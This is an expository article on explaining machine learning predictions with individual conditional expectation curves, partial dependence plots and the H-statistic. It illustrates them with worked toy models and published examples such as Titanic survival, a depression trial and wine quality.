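# Conditional expectation methods for explaining machine learning predictions

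## Predictions, averages and two test models

Conditional expectation methods are ways to explain the predictions of a trained machine learning model. An analyst changes one or a few of the model's inputs and records how the prediction changes, either for a single case or on average over many cases. The result is usually a curve, with the input's values on the horizontal axis and the prediction on the vertical axis.

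The methods apply mostly to tabular data, in which each row is a case (a house, a patient, a loan application) and each column is a feature (floor area, age, income). For example, *Explaining Machine Learning Predictive Models through Conditional Expectation Methods* (Ruiz-España, Arnal and colleagues, 2026) uses a table of 1990 United States census data with 20,640 rows, one per small district, and eight features, including median income and the average number of rooms. The task is to predict whether house values in a district are above or below the overall median. A learning algorithm uses rows with known outcomes to build a prediction function, written f, which turns any row of feature values into a prediction.

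Some prediction functions are easy to interpret. If f adds 2,000 euros to the price of a house for each square metre and 20,000 for each room, the effect of an extra room is clear from the formula. The effect is not clear in a random forest, which Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, describes as an average of many decision trees, each of which splits the space of feature values into regions at learned thresholds and gives each region one value. Even if every tree is open to inspection, reading hundreds of them does not give a usable summary of how rooms affect the predicted price. Researchers call such models black boxes and use them because, according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), they can be much more accurate than linear or logistic regression.

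Conditional expectation methods only require the analyst to submit rows to a model and collect its predictions, without examining how the model works internally. The same procedure therefore works for a random forest, a neural network or any other model with the same inputs. Such methods are usually called "model-agnostic".

An explanation may concern one prediction or the whole model. A random forest in *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a chapter of an online textbook on model exploration, gives a 47-year-old man travelling first class on the Titanic a survival probability of 0.246. A local explanation accounts for that number, while a global explanation describes how age or class affects the predictions across all passengers. The two can disagree. *Interpretable Machine Learning* points out that a feature that matters to a model's overall accuracy need not have the largest influence on the prediction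 for a given customer or house. Engineers often want both, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) recommends global analysis for finding the dominant inputs and checking that a model is physically realistic, and local analysis for looking into a particular failure or an optimal design. Both kinds of explanation describe the model, f. What would happen to a real passenger in another class is a causal question, which f alone cannot answer.

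Friedman (2001) proposed partial dependence, which gives one average curve for the whole data set, in *Greedy function approximation*, a paper on building accurate models out of many small trees. He also suggested checking the average by drawing separate curves for a few cases picked at random. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) developed this idea into individual conditional expectation (ICE), which draws one curve per case, in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. They had first circulated the method in 2013, and its other forerunners include the conditioning plots of the early 1990s. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, December 2016) introduced accumulated local effects (ALE) because partial dependence can mislead when features are correlated. In January 2026, Ruiz-España and colleagues extended ICE to several features at once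 and called the method Multivariate Conditional Expectation (MUCE).

### Distributions, correlation and interaction

All of these methods use a little statistics, which an invented set of 20 houses can illustrate. Ten of the houses have 80 square metres and ten have 160, and each has either three or five rooms. The prediction function is the one above, with 2,000 euros per square metre and 20,000 per room.

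| | 3 rooms | 5 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m² | 9 houses, predicted price €220,000 | 1 house, predicted price €260,000 |
| 160 m² | 1 house, predicted price €380,000 | 9 houses, predicted price €420,000 |

The expectation of a quantity, written E[ ], is its average, with each value weighted by how often it occurs. Ten houses have three rooms and ten have five, so the expected number of rooms is 4. The marginal distribution of a feature is how its values are spread over all cases, regardless of the other features. For rooms, it is an even split between three and five. A conditional distribution is the spread among only the cases with a given value of another feature. Among the 80-square-metre houses, nine in ten have three rooms and one in ten has five. Averaging over these houses gives the conditional expectation E[rooms | size = 80] = 3.2, where the bar means "given". The conditional expectation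 for the large houses is 4.8.

Correlation measures how closely two features follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the table, the correlation between size and number of rooms is 0.8, so larger houses tend to have more rooms. If the two features were independent, knowing a house's size would not help predict its number of rooms, and each conditional distribution would equal the marginal one.

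The difference matters when measuring how f depends on size, because each size must be paired with a number of rooms. Drawing the rooms from the marginal distribution gives five rooms to half of the small houses, although only one in ten has five. Real data produce even less realistic pairs. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot*, a textbook chapter on the method, gives the example of a 30-square-metre house with ten rooms. A model trained without any such houses still predicts a price for one, but that prediction is an extrapolation. Apley allows that a simple formula of the correct form might extrapolate reliably, but a flexible model such as a regression tree cannot be expected to, because its shape depends on the training data.

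Interaction is a property of f and correlation is a property of the data, so features can have either without the other. Two features interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. The features in the table do not interact, since two extra rooms add €40,000 to both a small house and a large one. They would interact if a room added €10,000 in a small house and €30,000 in a large one. Goldstein and colleagues express the absence of interaction as a sum, f = g + h, in which g involves only the feature of interest and h only the other features. Older texts can blur the distinction between interaction and correlation. Friedman wrote that partial dependence is a useful summary if a certain "dependence" is not too strong. He was referring to interaction rather than correlation, since he meant that the shape of the curve should not vary much with the other features.

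### What "conditional expectation" refers to

Papers use the phrase for quantities that average different things, and sometimes for one that involves no averaging. The 20 houses are enough to show the differences.

When a small house keeps its three rooms and only its size varies, the prediction rises by €160,000, from €220,000 at 80 square metres to €380,000 at 160. These predictions form a slice of f, the function f(size, 3). Friedman wrote that one "conditions on" the values of the other variables to draw such a slice, and Goldstein and colleagues describe their ICE plots as showing "estimated conditional expectation curves". However, the calculation does not average over cases. It changes the size of one house and produces one prediction for each size. MUCE uses the same kind of altered case but varies several features together.

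Averaging the predictions for all houses of 80 square metres gives 0.9 × 220,000 + 0.1 × 260,000 = €224,000, and the average at 160 square metres is €416,000. The rise of €192,000 is €32,000 more than on the slice. The extra €32,000 arises because the larger houses have 1.6 more rooms on average and f adds €20,000 for each room. This average is a true conditional expectation, written E[f(X1, X2) | X1 = x1], where capital letters stand for features that vary from case to case and small letters for particular values. Apley uses this expression to define the M plot, a curve of average predictions among cases with similar values of the feature of interest. The same kind of average underlies one version of the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a prediction among the features. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls that version "Conditional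 Expectations Shapley", and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the average as the expected prediction when some features stay at their observed values.

The phrase has an older use in regression, where it describes the quantity a model is meant to estimate. Let Y be the price for which a house actually sells. Two houses with the same size and number of rooms can sell for different prices, so the features determine only an average price, E[Y | X = x], where X stands for all the features together. This average is taken over the sale prices of houses whose recorded features are identical. Apley treats the fitted model f as an approximation of this average from the outset. Vowels notes that for a yes-or-no outcome, the average equals the probability of a yes.

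The regression target justifies the name of the ICE curve. If f(x) is close to E[Y | X = x] everywhere, then the slice f(size, 3) is close to the average price of three-room houses at each size, which is a conditional expectation of the outcome given every feature. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, which uses its title as the name for ICE curves, describes the curve as showing the "approximated expected value" of Y. The name is accurate only to the extent that f approximates the conditional expectation well, and in some ordinary situations it does not.

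Whether predictions can be read as conditional expectations depends partly on the training goal. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the standard reason for reading them this way, which is that the conditional expectation minimises squared error, the most common measure of error in training. A model trained on absolute error estimates the median price instead. Friedman's demonstration on real data, a model of titanium in 13,317 garnets, used a compromise between squared and absolute error, so those early partial dependence plots came from a model that did not strictly estimate the mean. A similar problem arises with classifiers when f returns the logarithm of a probability ratio, because a slice of f is then on a different scale from the probability.

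Extrapolation is a more serious problem. *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles*, another chapter of the textbook with the Titanic example, mentions an apartment with five rooms in 20 square metres. If no such apartment exists, there is no average price for f to approximate. The corresponding point on an ICE curve still correctly records what f returns, but it does not estimate a conditional expectation.

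Other names in the field are also confusing, so the formula is a safer guide than the label. The M in "M plot" stands for "marginal" because the plot leaves out the other features, although it averages over their conditional distribution. Apley complains in a footnote that some software, including the R package gbm, uses "marginal plot" for partial dependence, which does average over the marginal distribution. The textbook with the Titanic example uses the term "local-dependence profile" for an M plot.

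### Two models for calculating by hand

The house example distinguished the terms, but real features take many values. Two small models with continuous features show more of what each method does. Both models have two features, x1 and x2. Each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with expectation 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of its values lie between −1 and 1. The features are jointly normal with correlation 0.8.

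These assumptions determine every conditional distribution. Among cases with x1 = v, x2 is normal with mean 0.8v and standard deviation √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. When x1 = 1, for example, x2 has a mean of 0.8 rather than its overall mean of 0, and it varies less than it does over all cases.

The case to explain is (1, 0.5), meaning x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5. It is unremarkable because its x2 lies only half a standard deviation below what is typical for its x1. The point (2, −2) is very unusual, although neither value is rare alone. When x1 = 2, the typical x2 is 1.6, and −2 lies six standard deviations below that. A data set of ordinary size would contain no such case, so a prediction there would be an extrapolation.

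The unused-feature model is f(x1, x2) = x1. It ignores x2, although x2 is correlated with x1. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot* describes a similar hypothetical model of house prices, in which only the number of rooms affects the price and living area merely rises with the number of rooms. For the case (1, 0.5), the unused-feature model predicts 1. Its average prediction over all cases is the expectation of x1, which is 0.

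The product model is f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, and its prediction for the same case is 0.5. Its average prediction equals the correlation between the features, 0.8, because both features have expectation 0 and standard deviation 1. The prediction for this case is therefore 0.3 below the average in the product model, compared with 1 above the average in the unused-feature model.

*Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* uses the model (x1 + 1)·x2, which is similar to the product model, with x2 exactly equal to x1. Perfect correlation simplifies the algebra, but it reduces each conditional distribution to a single point, and changing one feature alone produces a combination that never occurs. A correlation of 0.8 avoids that extreme. In Apley's toy example, the features are similarly meant to depend on each other strongly enough to leave large regions without data, but not so strongly that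 their effects become indistinguishable.

Both functions are known exactly, with no training and no outcome Y, so a badly fitted model cannot be the cause of a misleading curve. The correct effect of each input is also known in advance. In the unused-feature model, raising x1 by 1 always raises the prediction by 1, and changing x2 does nothing. In the product model, raising x1 by 1 changes the prediction by the value of x2, so the prediction rises by 0.5 for the case (1, 0.5), stays the same when x2 = 0, and falls when x2 is negative.

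## Individual conditional expectation curves

An ICE curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. If c stands for the case's values of all the other features, its ICE curve is the function

ICE(v) = f(v, c),

where v is the value that the analyst substitutes for the feature of interest. When v equals the case's real value, the curve passes through the model's actual prediction for that case.

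Goldstein and colleagues set out the procedure as a short algorithm:

1. Pick a case and keep its other features as they are.
2. Choose a grid, which is a list of values for the feature of interest.
3. Substitute each grid value in turn and record the model's prediction for the altered case.
4. Plot the predictions against the grid values and join them with lines.
5. Repeat with the same grid for the other cases.

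In the original algorithm, the grid contains every observed value of the feature. Each curve therefore uses only values that occur in the data, but the number of predictions grows with the square of the number of cases. For the 20,640 census districts, one feature could require up to 426 million predictions. Goldstein, Kapelner and Bleich (2026), in *Individual Conditional Expectation Plot Toolbox*, describe version 1.2 of ICEbox, their R package for these plots. It removes duplicate values from the grid and lets the analyst ask for fewer points.

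An even grid spaces its values equally. The software in *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* places 101 points this way by default, which would reduce the census calculation to about 2.1 million predictions. Ruiz-España and colleagues also space their points evenly, from the lowest to the highest value in the training data. One extreme row can therefore stretch the grid and leave few points where most cases lie.

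A quantile grid avoids this by placing equal shares of the cases between neighbouring points. For a standard normal feature such as x1, a grid at every tenth percentile from the 10th to the 90th has all nine points between −1.28 and 1.28, whereas nine evenly spaced points from −3 to 3 put only three in that range. But the quantile grid has few points in the tails, where an analyst may be looking for odd predictions.

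### Curves for the two test models

For the case (1, 0.5), the curve for x1 keeps x2 at 0.5, and the curve for x2 keeps x1 at 1. In the unused-feature model, f = x1, these curves are f(v, 0.5) = v and f(1, v) = 1. In the product model, f = x1·x2, they are f(v, 0.5) = 0.5v and f(1, v) = v.

| Curve for the case (1, 0.5) | v = −2 | v = −1 | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused-feature model, x1 varies | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
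| Unused-feature model, x2 varies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product model, x1 varies | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Product model, x2 varies | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The flat line correctly shows that the unused-feature model ignores x2. In the product model, the slope of each curve equals the value of the feature that stays fixed, so the x2 curve is twice as steep as the x1 curve.

The whole curve is determined by f and the chosen case, so the correlation of 0.8 affects only how realistic the points are, not the calculations. Among cases with x2 = 0.5, x1 has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The point (−2, 0.5) is therefore four standard deviations below that mean, and the prediction there is an extrapolation.

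Plotting curves for more cases makes the difference between the models clearer. In the unused-feature model, every case has the same x1 curve, and the x2 curves are horizontal lines at different heights. In the product model, the x1 curves are straight lines through the origin that rise for cases with a positive x2 and fall for cases with a negative x2.

### Parallel curves and interactions

Suppose that the feature of interest does not interact with the others, so that f(v, c) = g(v) + h(c). Take any two cases and call the values of their other features a and b. At each grid value v, the gap between their curves is

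f(v, a) − f(v, b) = [g(v) + h(a)] − [g(v) + h(b)] = h(a) − h(b).

The value v cancels out, so the gap between the curves is constant and they are parallel. They can bend, as long as they all bend the same way.

Therefore, if the gap between any two curves changes, f is not a sum of this kind, and the feature of interest interacts with at least one other feature. In the product model, the x1 curve is 0.5v for a case with x2 = 0.5 and −v for a case with x2 = −1. The gap between these curves is 1.5v, which rises from −3 at v = −2 to 3 at v = 2.

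Conversely, if the curves are parallel for every possible combination c of the other features, then f(v, c) = g(v) + h(c). We can set g(v) = f(v, c0), where c0 is any fixed combination. The gap f(v, c) − f(v, c0) does not depend on v, so it can serve as h(c). A real plot contains only some cases and some grid values, so parallel curves rule out an interaction only for those.

Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome was x1² + x2 plus random noise. They fitted a generalised additive model, which adds up smooth curves, with an extra term that allowed an interaction between x1 and x2. The ICE curves for x1 were similar parabolas at different heights, so the extra term had little effect on the model's predictions.

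An interaction can also affect only part of a feature's range. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, use a random forest to predict heart disease from 11 features, including a three-level measure of the slope of an electrocardiogram segment. The patients' curves for this feature are mostly parallel between levels 2 and 3 but not between levels 1 and 2.

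For a classifier, whether the curves are parallel depends on the scale of the predictions. If a model adds 1 to the log-odds of a disease (the logarithm of the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it) whenever a patient has a certain symptom, the curves are parallel on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, the symptom raises one patient's risk from 50% to 73% and another's from 5% to 13%, so the model appears to contain an interaction. ICEbox can convert probabilities to log-odds before drawing the curves.

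### Centred, derivative and coloured plots

When the curves start at very different heights, it is hard to see whether they are parallel. Goldstein and colleagues offer two transformations of the curves and a colouring scheme. They illustrate these with a random forest that predicts median home prices in areas of Boston. The feature of interest is age, which they describe as the average age of an area's homes.

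A centred ICE curve (c-ICE) subtracts the prediction at a reference value x* from the whole curve:

c-ICE(v) = f(v, c) − f(x*, c).

A centred curve shows how much a case's prediction changes as the feature moves away from x*. All the curves are zero at v = x*. Without an interaction they coincide everywhere, because h(c) cancels and leaves g(v) − g(x*). In the product model with x* = −2, the centred x1 curve is x2·(v + 2). At v = 2 it is 2 for a case with x2 = 0.5 and −4 for a case with x2 = −1.

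Goldstein and colleagues recommend the lowest or highest observed value as the centring point x*. In the Boston model, centring at the lowest age shows that the predicted price rises with age in some areas and falls in others. The differences reach about 14% of the range of observed prices. However, the lowest or highest value may be unrealistic for many cases given their other features, and an extrapolated prediction there would shift the whole centred curve up or down.

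A derivative ICE curve (d-ICE) plots the slope at each value:

d-ICE(v) = ∂f(v, c)/∂v.

The derivative plot shows where along the feature the cases respond differently. Without an interaction, every case has the same slope g′(v), and the plot shows a single line. In the product model, the slope for x1 is x2, so each case has a horizontal line at its own height. The standard deviation of the slopes at each v is a useful summary. It is 0 everywhere for x1 in the unused-feature model and 1 everywhere in the product model. In the Boston model, the slopes are close to zero when age is below about 60, but above 60 some are positive and others negative.

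Estimating slopes requires some smoothing, because a tree-based model's predictions change in steps, with no useful slope between them. A simulation by Goldstein and colleagues shows how narrow an interaction can be. The outcome contains the term −5·x2 when x3 is negative and +5·x2 otherwise, and x3 ranges from −1 to 1. In their fitted model, the slopes for x3 vary mainly where x3 is between −0.025 and 0.025. A grid with points 0.1 apart would spread the jump at x3 = 0 over an interval at least 0.1 wide.

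Too much smoothing can blur the jump in the same way. By default, version 1.2 of ICEbox estimates each slope from a moving window that covers 30% of the grid. If the values of x3 were evenly spread, the window would be 0.6 wide, twelve times the width of the interaction. An analyst who expects sharp thresholds may need a narrower window.

Colouring leaves the curves unchanged but gives the curve for case i a colour based on x_ik, its value of a second feature. If that feature is categorical, each category gets its own colour. If it is continuous, the shades run from light for low values to dark for high ones. The colours show which other feature is associated with the differences between curves. In the Boston model, the predicted price tends to rise with age in areas where homes have more rooms than the median, and to fall in areas where they have fewer.

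The colours do not prove that the second feature takes part in the interaction. If the data included a third feature that was correlated with x2 but unused by the product model, colouring the x1 curves by that feature would also tend to separate rising lines from falling ones.

### Depression treatments and white wine

The best-known example in Goldstein and colleagues' paper uses data from a clinical trial of depression treatments. They excluded the placebo group, leaving 156 patients who received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The outcome was each patient's score on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale after 15 weeks, with lower scores meaning less depression. A conventional linear analysis had found no statistically significant difference between the two treatments.

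Goldstein and colleagues fitted a model to predict the score from the treatment and 37 covariates, such as age, income and earlier medication. They used Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The treatment has only two values, so each ICE curve is a line between two predictions, one for each treatment. The average of the lines is flat, which agrees with the linear analysis, but the individual lines cross.

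The centred lines show predicted differences between the treatments from −3 to +3 points, almost 20% of the range of observed scores. Goldstein and colleagues consider differences this large highly clinically significant. Colouring the lines by marital status shows that the model generally predicts better results with cognitive therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

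These are differences between predictions, and each patient received only one treatment, so the curves alone do not establish a treatment effect. The model is also hard to check, because Goldstein and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores it accounts for (about 40%) on the same patients they used to fit it. With 156 patients and 38 inputs, a flexible model could find some differences by chance. Padmanabhan and colleagues similarly warn that apparent differences between patients in medical ICE plots can result from noise or overfitting.

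The white-wine example has far more data. A small neural network uses 11 chemical measurements to predict the quality scores of about 5,000 Portuguese wines. Each score is the median from three blind tasters. On average, the predicted score rises with pH. The curves show this pattern for wines with a high alcohol content, but for many wines with less alcohol the predicted score falls as pH increases, then rises again at pH values where the data contain no such wines. The slopes differ most at low pH.

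### The line-up test

Curves that are not parallel prove that the model contains an interaction, but the process behind the data may not contain one, because a flexible algorithm can produce non-parallel curves from purely additive data. Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test for whether the process is additive, based on a police line-up.

The null hypothesis is that the expected outcome is a sum g + h, where g depends only on the feature of interest and h only on the other features. The analyst first estimates g and h by backfitting, which alternately fits each function to what the other leaves unexplained. The sum of the two estimates gives an additive prediction for every case, and the residuals are the differences between the actual outcomes and these predictions.

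The analyst then shuffles or resamples the residuals and adds them back to the additive predictions to create artificial outcomes with no interaction between the feature of interest and the others. Fitting the original learning algorithm to these outcomes and drawing an ICE plot shows how uneven the curves can look without a real interaction. The analyst does this 19 times, places the real plot at random among the artificial ones, and asks a viewer to find the plot that looks different. If the null hypothesis is true, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice is significant at the 0.05 level.

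The test assumes that the estimates of g and h are good. If they aren't, the real plot may stand out for reasons unrelated to interaction. Resampling also assumes that the errors are interchangeable between cases. If some cases have larger errors than others, Goldstein and colleagues suggest shuffling only the signs of the residuals, but this requires positive and negative errors of the same size to be equally likely.

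The viewer must also not have seen the real plot before. Goldstein and colleagues print their plots of both real data sets several pages before the line-ups, so readers of the paper are not ideal judges. They also chose pH because it was the most illustrative of the wine measurements, but the 0.05 level applies when the feature is chosen before looking at the curves.

In the depression line-up, Goldstein and colleagues could clearly identify the real plot and rejected additivity at the 0.05 level. They thought it would stand out even among more than 20 plots. The wine result was much weaker because two plots had the widest range of effects and the most curvature, and only one of them was real. A viewer could easily have chosen the other, which came from a neural network trained on outcomes without any interaction between pH and the other features. Goldstein and colleagues therefore claim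 only modest evidence of an interaction in the wine data, although the original plot seemed to show one clearly.

ICEbox 1.2 includes a function for the test, but its default line-up has 10 plots in total, so a correct choice is significant only at the 0.10 level. The analyst has to request 20 plots to match the original test.

### One curve for one case

When the question concerns a single prediction, one curve is enough. This curve is usually called a ceteris paribus profile, from the Latin for "other things being equal". Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, define an ICE plot as a collection of such curves.

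The Titanic example in *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* shows how to read an individual conditional expectation curve. If only the class of the 47-year-old first-class passenger changes, the random forest's prediction falls from 0.246 to 0.054 in second class and 0.100 in third. It rises to 0.454 for deck crew and falls to 0.096 for engineering crew and 0.092 for restaurant staff. Since these categories have no natural order, a bar chart is more suitable than a line. The chapter's text describes the change for restaurant staff as the largest, but its numbers show a larger change for deck crew. The deck crew prediction is for an unlikely person, a crew member with a passenger's fare.

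Profiles for the same passenger are useful for comparing models. A logistic regression predicts a substantially higher chance of survival if he were under 20, whereas the random forest does so only if he were under about 13. A higher fare slightly increases his predicted chance of survival in the regression but decreases it in the forest.

Some explanation software can draw a single ICE curve, although Ruiz-España and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the original ICE software and widely used libraries such as scikit-learn cannot. *Instance Level Profile as Ceteris Paribus*, a help page for the R package DALEX, describes a function that takes a new observation and calculates its profiles. The package's automated tests, in *test predict profile*, calculate profiles from a single row of data. Python users have had the same option in pyCeterisParibus, whose developers have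 since moved the method to the Python version of DALEX.

The original software, ICEbox, is closer to their description. It can plot a single curve after calculating curves for many rows. It can also calculate curves for chosen rows only, but the default grid then contains only the values found in those rows, so according to the manual by Goldstein and colleagues, a curve built from one row would have just one grid value unless the analyst changed the setting.

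Ruiz-España and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the inventors of ICE, Goldstein and colleagues, meant it for exploring data sets, not for explaining single predictions. That was its main use in their 2014 paper, but they also suggested drawing one curve per feature for a single new observation, to show how sensitive its prediction is to each feature. The version by Ruiz-España and colleagues stores only the lowest and highest training value of each feature, so an analyst can draw a curve for a new case without access to the training data. They also provide a stability index that summarises how much the curve varies near the case.

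A single curve is easy to misread when features interact, because it varies only one of them. In the product model, raising x1 by 1 for the case (1, 0.5) increases the prediction by 0.5, and raising x2 by 1 increases it by 1. Raising both by 1 increases the prediction by 2.5, from 0.5 to 2 × 1.5 = 3. This is 1 more than the sum of the separate increases, 1.5, because of the interaction, and neither curve includes that extra 1.

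The definition of ICE allows several features to vary together, but a plot can practically show only two, as a surface. The number of surfaces grows quickly with the number of features, and the depression model's 38 inputs already form 703 pairs. Even with one feature at a time, *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* points out, a model with hundreds of features produces a daunting number of plots. The chapter suggests small panels with the most important features first.

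Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against ICE plots when there are so many cases that the overlapping lines become unreadable. In their own plots, they draw the patients' curves in grey and highlight one in red, so that readers can compare it with the rest.

Another remedy is to draw fewer curves. ICEbox can select cases whose values of the feature of interest are evenly spread over its quantiles. This selection ignores the other features, so it may leave out a small group of cases with unusual curves. ICEbox can also group curves of similar shape and draw one average curve per group, with thicker lines for larger groups. The analyst has to choose the number of groups. With one group, the result is the average of all the curves, which is the partial dependence.

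## Partial dependence and what averaging hides

Partial dependence averages the ICE curves of all cases. If C stands for the other features, which vary from case to case, the partial dependence at the value v is

PD(v) = E[f(v, C)] = ∫ f(v, c) dP(c),

where P is the marginal distribution of the other features. The integral takes the prediction at v for every combination c and weights it by how common c is over all cases. It ignores how common c is among the cases that really have the value v.

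The analyst doesn't know P exactly and therefore averages over the N cases in the data:

PD(v) ≈ [f(v, c₁) + f(v, c₂) + … + f(v, c_N)] / N.

The table below shows this for x1 in the product model, f = x1·x2, with four cases. Each of the first four rows is one case's ICE curve, and each entry in the last row is the average of the four entries above it.

| Case (x1, x2) | v = −2 | v = −1 | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
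|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (−1, −1.5) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| (1.5, 1) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 0.4) | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Partial dependence | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The estimated curve is 0.1v, because x2 averages 0.1 in these four cases. Calculating the table takes 20 predictions, one for each of five grid points in each of four cases. In general, the number of predictions is the number of grid points times the number of cases. A full ICE plot uses the same predictions, so an analyst who has calculated a partial dependence curve can draw the ICE curves behind it without making any more.

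### What the average recovers

If the feature of interest does not interact with the others, then f(v, c) = g(v) + h(c), and

PD(v) = E[g(v) + h(C)] = g(v) + E[h(C)].

The last term does not depend on v, so the curve is g shifted vertically by a constant. Analysts often subtract the curve's mean, which gives the centred partial dependence.

Partial dependence gives the correct effect of size for the 20 houses, even though size and number of rooms are correlated. The houses have four rooms on average, so the partial dependence is 2,000 × 80 + 20,000 × 4 = €240,000 at 80 square metres and €400,000 at 160. The rise of €160,000 excludes the extra €32,000 that came from averaging only over the houses of each size. Partial dependence is also correct for the unused-feature model, f = x1, where the curve for x1 is the line v and the curve for x2 is flat.

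When only one feature is known, the best guess for a prediction is the average prediction among cases with that feature value. For a house of 80 square metres, this is €224,000, whereas the partial dependence curve gives €240,000. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) describes the curve as the best guess, but this is not generally true when features are correlated.

Partial dependence can also recover the shape of a product. If f(v, c) = g(v)·h(c), then PD(v) = g(v)·E[h(C)], which is g multiplied by a constant. However, the constant depends on the cases and can be zero. In the product model, the constant is E[x2] = 0, so the exact partial dependence on x1 is flat at zero. The slope of 0.1 in the table is due to chance in the four cases used.

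The flat curve describes the model poorly. The slope of each case's ICE curve for x1 equals that case's value of x2. This slope is more than 0.1 from zero in 92% of cases, and its mean absolute value is 0.80. If the same model f were applied to a population in which x2 had a mean of 1, the partial dependence on x1 would be a line with slope 1.

A flat partial dependence curve can therefore mean either that the model ignores the feature or that the feature's positive and negative effects cancel out. The two test models are an example of each, and the partial dependence on x2 is flat at zero in both.

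### A simulation with cancelling effects

Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated the same failure with a trained model. They simulated 1,000 cases from

Y = 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·1[X3 ≥ 0] + noise,

where 1[X3 ≥ 0] equals 1 if X3 is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The three features are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. Raising X2 by 1 therefore lowers the expected outcome by 5 in about half of the cases and raises it by 5 in the rest.

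The model uses stochastic gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A scatterplot of Y against X2 shows that the two are related, but the partial dependence on X2 is nearly flat, which wrongly suggests that X2 has no meaningful relationship with the prediction. The ICE curves are close to straight lines, some rising and some falling, so they nearly cancel when averaged. The features are independent, so correlation cannot explain the flat average.

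The average curve for X3 is also flat, because moving X3 from just below zero to just above it changes the expected outcome by 10·X2, which is positive for half of the cases and negative for the other half. The derivative curves for X3 in the previous section, which come from this simulation, show the change near zero.

An average curve can mislead even when the effects it averages don't cancel completely. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, give the example of a model that predicts bike rentals from the hour of the day and other features. The hour has a different effect on working days and days off, and the average curve represents neither well. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives a similar example, using a model with a separate curve for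 each type of day. In that model, 8 am contributes +246 to the predicted number of rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off.

### Two-feature plots and the H-statistic

One remedy is to vary two features together and average over the rest:

PD(u, v) = E[f(u, v, C)],

where C now stands for all features except the two of interest. The result is a surface, usually drawn as a heat map. The product model has no further features to average over, so its surface is u·v, the model itself. The plot shows the whole interaction.

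With more features, the analyst has to choose the right pair to plot. In the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, a surface for X2 and X3 would show the change in slope, but a surface for X1 and X2 would still be almost flat in the direction of X2, because it averages over X3. Trying every pair takes many predictions. With 20 grid values per feature, one surface for the 20,640 census districts takes 8.3 million predictions, and the eight features form 28 pairs.

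Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, proposed a number that measures how strongly two features interact, now known as the H-statistic. If features 1 and 2 do not interact, their centred surface is the sum of their two centred curves. The statistic measures how far this fails:

H² = Σ [PD₁₂(x1, x2) − PD₁(x1) − PD₂(x2)]² / Σ PD₁₂(x1, x2)².

Both sums run over the cases in the data, and each partial dependence function has its mean subtracted. H² is the share of the surface's variance that the sum of the two separate curves does not explain. A second version compares the full prediction function with the sum of one feature's curve and the joint partial dependence on all the other features. Analysts can use it to check whether a feature interacts with any others before looking for which ones.

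The statistic distinguishes the two test models. In the product model, the centred surface is x1·x2 − 0.8 and both curves are zero, so H² = 1. In the unused-feature model, the surface is x1 and the curve for x1 equals the surface, so H² = 0.

But H² is a ratio, and its value depends on the features' separate effects as well as their interaction. Adding 3·x1 to the product model leaves the interaction unchanged but reduces H² to 0.15. The model 0.01·x1·x2, whose interaction is a hundred times weaker than the original, still has H² = 1. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, found the same problem in a simulation with small separate effects. H² averaged close to 1 for two interactions, although one was twice as strong as the other. Friedman and Popescu had anticipated that an interaction could be clearly present but have little influence on the predictions. To measure this influence,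 they suggested dividing by the variance of all the model's predictions instead.

It is also unclear how large H² must be to count as evidence of an interaction in the process that generated the data. A fitted model picks up some interaction by chance, and correlated features make this more likely. If x1 and x2 are almost equal, for example, a model can represent x1² as x1·x2 with little loss of accuracy. Friedman and Popescu therefore compare H² with the values that chance can produce. Much as in the line-up test of Goldstein and colleagues, they create artificial data sets without interactions by adding shuffled residuals to the predictions of an additive model. They then retrain the full model on each data set and recalculate H².

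Even a reliable H² is only one number. It does not show whether x1 raises the prediction when x2 is high or lowers it.

### Splitting the cases into regions

Regional effect methods divide the cases into groups and draw a separate partial dependence curve for each. The aim is to find groups whose ICE curves have similar shapes, so that each average curve represents its group well. A simple rule such as "working days" should describe each group.

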